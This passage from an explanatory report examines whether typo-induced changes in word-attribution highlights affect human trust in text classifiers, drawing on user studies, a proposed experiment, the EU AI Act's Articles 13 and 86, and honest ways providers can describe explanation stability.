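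After each task, participants rated five statements about the system's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings did not differ significantly between stable and unstable charts. The paper's second measure, "behaviour-based trust", was significantly higher with stable charts (*t* = 3.842). With 30 participants, this corresponds to a fairly large average difference of 0.70 standard deviations (3.842/√30), but each person did only two tasks per condition.

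The second measure is the share of a participant's decisions that were "appropriate", a word the paper doesn't define further. If it means correct, a participant who ignored an erratic chart and worked out the right grade from the student's record can score higher on "trust" than one who trusted the chart and chose the wrong grade. The result may therefore show that stable charts were more useful rather than more trusted, which would still matter to a bank.

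Another part of the study complicates this interpretation. Participants did better with a chart than without one, but about equally well whether the chart was accurate or deliberately distorted. In that part, they could see the true importance of each fact, so they may have corrected for the distortion. The study also had so few participants that it could have missed a real difference.

### Random highlights on offensive tweets

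The closest evidence on text comes from Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. Participants imagined that they managed a company's social media and had to find offensive tweets. They first labelled 15 tweets by themselves, then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's label shown on each one and, in most conditions, four words highlighted.

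The three classifiers were 97%, 76% and 3% accurate. The researchers trained the last one on reversed labels. The highlights marked either the words that most affected the classifier's label or words drawn at random. To check the difference, the researchers deleted everything in each tweet except the four highlighted words. The 97%-accurate classifier then kept its original label for 98% of tweets with the real highlights and 74% with the random ones.

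The 286 valid participants each saw only one of the nine combinations, which makes about 32 people per combination. These are their average scores on a 19-item trust questionnaire:

| Classifier's accuracy | Real highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy had the largest effect on trust. Highlights never increased stated trust, and random ones clearly reduced it for the 76%-accurate classifier, from 2.6 to 2.2. That fall is more than three times the standard error of a difference between two groups, which is about 0.12 given a standard deviation of about 0.5 within each group. The fall from 3.0 to 2.7 with the best classifier is less certain, but it occurred with both real and random highlights. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that even real highlights can disappoint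 people, because the classifier relies on statistical patterns while people expect humanlike reasons.

Behaviour didn't always match the questionnaire. The researchers compared each participant's first and second labels and counted how often people changed their minds when they had the opportunity. These are the rates for the 76%-accurate classifier:

| Change of mind | Real highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
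|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the classifier's correct label after first disagreeing | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Accepted its wrong label after first disagreeing | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Rejected its wrong label after first agreeing | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Rejected its correct label after first agreeing | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

People who saw random highlights corrected mistakes they had shared with the classifier almost four times as often as people who saw no highlights, but they accepted helpful corrections less often. The random highlights seem to have made them more independent of the classifier, so a fall in trust can prevent some errors and cause others.

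With the 97%-accurate classifier, participants who saw no highlights reported the most trust, but they gave in to a wrong label in only 6% of opportunities. The rate was 17% with random highlights and 36% with real ones. A classifier this accurate makes at most one mistake in 15 tweets, so 36% may represent only 11 or 12 people, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous and highly variable. Still, a bank that relied only on a questionnaire could miss this kind of overtrust.

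Highlighting random words only approximates an unstable explanation. Four words chosen at random from a tweet of 14 or 15 words include the most important one a little over a quarter of the time, and many of the others will be words like "the" and "my". A typo more often moves the highlight from one important word to another, such as from "threatened" to "refund", and either looks reasonable. Random highlights are also unfaithful by design, but a highlight that moves after a typo can be faithful if the classifier now relies on the new word.

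Participants also saw each tweet with only one set of highlights, so they could judge whether the highlights made sense but not whether a small edit would change them. The drop in trust from 2.6 to 2.2 is therefore evidence about implausible explanations. It can't be used to predict how much trust a bank would lose if a typo changed its highlights.

### When a user would notice

Most reviewers see only one version of a message, so they have nothing to compare the highlight with. In an invented example, ten reviewers handle 10,000 messages a month, 3,000 of which contain a typo, and the typo changes the top word in 14% of those, or 420 messages. If 100 customers resend their message with the spelling corrected, the top word changes in about 14 pairs, and the same reviewer receives both copies in only one or two of them. The team could therefore miss hundreds of unstable explanations a month.

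Auditors are in a different position because they can rerun a message with one word corrected. This may be why auditors made the complaint that Zhang and colleagues report from Workday.

People may not read evidence of a problem even when it is on the screen. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the incorrect option inside one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. They spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

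The 87% probably overstates how often people ignore explanations that matter to them. The instruction appeared in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, so nobody had much reason to read on. The participants were also paid online workers with no stake in the students' futures, and the researchers later judged the instruction too well hidden. A bank reviewer who has to choose a department might look more carefully. But the study suggests that the reviewer will only glance at a highlight that confirms what they already thought.

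People can use inconsistency as a warning when they see it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 participants difficult factual questions and a language model's answers, some with supporting details. These details made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. But when the details contradicted each other, participants relied less on incorrect answers than when the details were consistent or absent.

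The contradictions arose naturally in the model's responses, so the responses that contained them may have differed from the others in other ways. The details were also arguments for the answer, not scores for the words in the input. Most importantly for word attributions, both halves of a contradiction appeared in the same response. The bank's reviewer sees "refund" without knowing that the corrected message would have highlighted "threatened", so the inconsistency could warn the reviewer only if the screen showed both words.

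A reviewer might also become suspicious because the highlighted word isn't the one they would have picked. How useful that suspicion is as a check depends on how much people agree about which words matter. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, asked up to 42 French speakers to label ten short texts as news or opinion and highlight the words behind their choice. The researchers compared these highlights with word scores from 100 versions of CamemBERT that differed only in training seed.

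People highlighted fewer words than the models did, usually in longer phrases. Agreement within each group fell when only the most important word counted, and it fell much further among the models. People were more consistent on opinion pieces, which often contain obviously subjective wording, while the models were more consistent on news.

This suggests that a reviewer is most likely to question a highlight when one word stands out to nearly everyone. If "threatened" seems the obvious reason for a flag, a highlight on "today" will look odd. When a message has several reasonable candidates, reviewers would disagree about which word matters most, and a change from one to another would look normal. Bogaert and colleagues chose their ten texts from 16 that all of the first 26 annotators had labelled the same way, so people might agree less on harder texts. Their comparison also measures differences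 between people, not how one person's choice of words changes after a typo.

Users' impressions of consistency may also be unreliable. In Papenmeier and colleagues' study, the 3%-accurate classifier always gave the opposite label to the 97%-accurate one, so the two were equally predictable. Participants who saw real highlights still rated the better classifier's predictability at 3.0 and the worse one's at 2.0. They seem to have judged predictability partly by whether they agreed with the labels. If the bank's reviewers are asked whether the highlights seem consistent, their answers could therefore reveal more about the classifier's accuracy than about the explainer.

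### The experiment with typos

None of these five studies showed people explanations of the same message with and without a misspelling. An experiment that did so could work as follows:

1. Collect real customer messages with typos, correct them, and keep the pairs in which the classifier's label stays the same but the top word changes. Add pairs in which the top word doesn't change. Use a deterministic explainer so that sampling error doesn't cause the changes.
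2. Have specialists decide which department should handle each message, without seeing any highlights.
3. Ask reviewers to choose a department for each message. Show one group the highlight from the misspelt version, another the highlight from the corrected version, and a third no highlight. All three groups should read the same misspelt text, so that only the highlight differs.
4. Show a fourth group both highlights, with a note that the result depends on the spelling.
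5. Record stated trust, how often reviewers choose the department that the highlight suggests, and how often that choice is correct.

The third group is needed because even a stable highlight might do harm. The fourth tests whether people use visible instability as a warning, as they did with the contradictions in Kim and colleagues' study. Researchers should report the results separately for changes that come from the classifier and changes that come from the explainer.

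If scores vary as much as they did in Papenmeier and colleagues' study, the questionnaire needs about 25 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4, and about 100 per group for a difference of 0.2. Detecting a fall in correct choices from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 independent decisions per group, and more in practice because decisions by the same reviewer tend to be similar.

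### What the EU AI Act requires

The two articles of the European Union's 2024 AI Act that bear most directly on explanations don't mention consistency or stability, though companies that sell explanation tools could easily present stability as a legal duty under the Act. Both articles apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which depends on how the system is used. The uses listed in Annex III include recruitment and credit scoring, so a tool that screens job applicants is much more likely to be covered than one that only sorts a bank's complaints.

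Article 13 deals with what the provider, usually the company that develops the system, owes the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that are complete, correct and clear. They have to cover:

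- the accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect them
- any technical means the system has of providing information that helps explain its output, where applicable
- information that deployers need to interpret the output, where applicable
- measures for human oversight, including technical ones that help deployers interpret the output.

Typos are a foreseeable circumstance in customer messages, so a provider that knows they make the classifier less accurate should say so in the instructions. It is less clear whether this duty covers typos that change only the explanation. The Act ties "robustness" here to Article 15, which concerns the system's performance, and doesn't mention the robustness of explanations. But if the provider supplies highlights to help people interpret the output, deployers can't interpret them correctly without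 knowing that a typo may change them. It is therefore reasonable to read Article 13 as requiring providers to disclose known instability, though the text gives much less support for requiring them to eliminate it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision can demand that the deployer give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, provided they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

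A list of word scores, however stable, may not satisfy this legal requirement, because it doesn't explain what the organisation did with the classifier's output. If a manager rejected an applicant after reading a flagged message, the explanation has to cover the manager's decision as well as the flag.

One argument for stability under Article 86 is really an argument for accuracy, and a consistent reason isn't necessarily accurate. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must allow people to challenge the decision effectively. An applicant who receives the wrong reason may spend the appeal contesting something that didn't influence the decision.

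In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the application dates of the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13, but not the date for Article 86.

| Article | Who must explain to whom | Formal date of application | When it can have practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
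| 13 | Provider to deployer | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I | The same dates |
| 86 | Deployer to affected person | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The last column differs for Article 86 because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation to member states about the draft, explained that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 can be in force without binding anyone. The draft would have let the Commission bring the rules forward. The adopted regulation sets fixed dates instead, but the same reasoning applies. As of December 2026, neither article gives the bank's customers an enforceable right to an explanation.

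Systems already in use before the high-risk rules apply are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

Other law may already apply. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 may have limited practical impact because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contains an equivalent right. The bank should therefore take legal advice on how it uses the classifier rather than assume it has no duties until 2027.

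### What a provider can honestly say

A provider can describe its explanations accurately before the legal questions are settled. The claims in the left column below go further than the usual evidence supports. The figures in the right column are invented.

| Tempting claim | More accurate statement |
|---|---|
| "The highlight shows why the system flagged this message." | "The highlighted word had the largest estimated effect on the flag. Other words may have mattered almost as much." |
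| "Our explanations are robust to typos." | "In 800 English messages with one or two typos each, the top word changed in 14% (95% interval: 12% to 16%)." |
| "The same message always gets the same explanation." | "Reruns give the same result because we fix the random seed. With different seeds, the top word changed in 3% of unedited messages." |
| "Users trust our explanations." | "Reviewers chose the correct department in 82% of cases with highlights and 79% without." |
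| "We meet the EU AI Act's requirement for consistent explanations." | "Articles 13 and 86 contain no such wording. Our instructions describe how typos affect the highlights." |

Auditors need enough detail to repeat the test. The provider should give them the classifier version, the explainer and its settings, the noisy messages, and the rule for matching misspelt words with their originals. The report should also state how often the label changed, how many explanations had near-ties, and which languages and groups of writers the test covered.

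Reporting the causes of these changes separately also helps. If the top word changed in 112 of the 800 messages, the provider might report that 50 were near-ties, 40 reflected a change in the classifier's response, 12 came from the explainer, and 10 remained unexplained. An auditor could then see that a new explainer would fix only a few of the 112.

Reviewers need something much shorter. They spend a few seconds on each explanation, so a paragraph of warnings in a manual probably won't help them. The review software could run the explainer on both the original message and a spell-checked copy, and add a note only when the top words differ: "As typed: refund. With spelling corrected: threatened. Read the full message before choosing a department." This doubles the computation needed to explain each message that contains a typo. The note also has to make clear that the classifier used the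 message as typed.

Such a note might make reviewers more careful, as the contradictions in Kim and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. It might also make them ignore correct highlights, since Papenmeier and colleagues' random highlights made users accept fewer correct labels as well. Kim and colleagues advise testing such warnings with users before deployment. For the bank, that means checking whether more messages reach the right department, because reviewers could report trusting the screen more without making better decisions.
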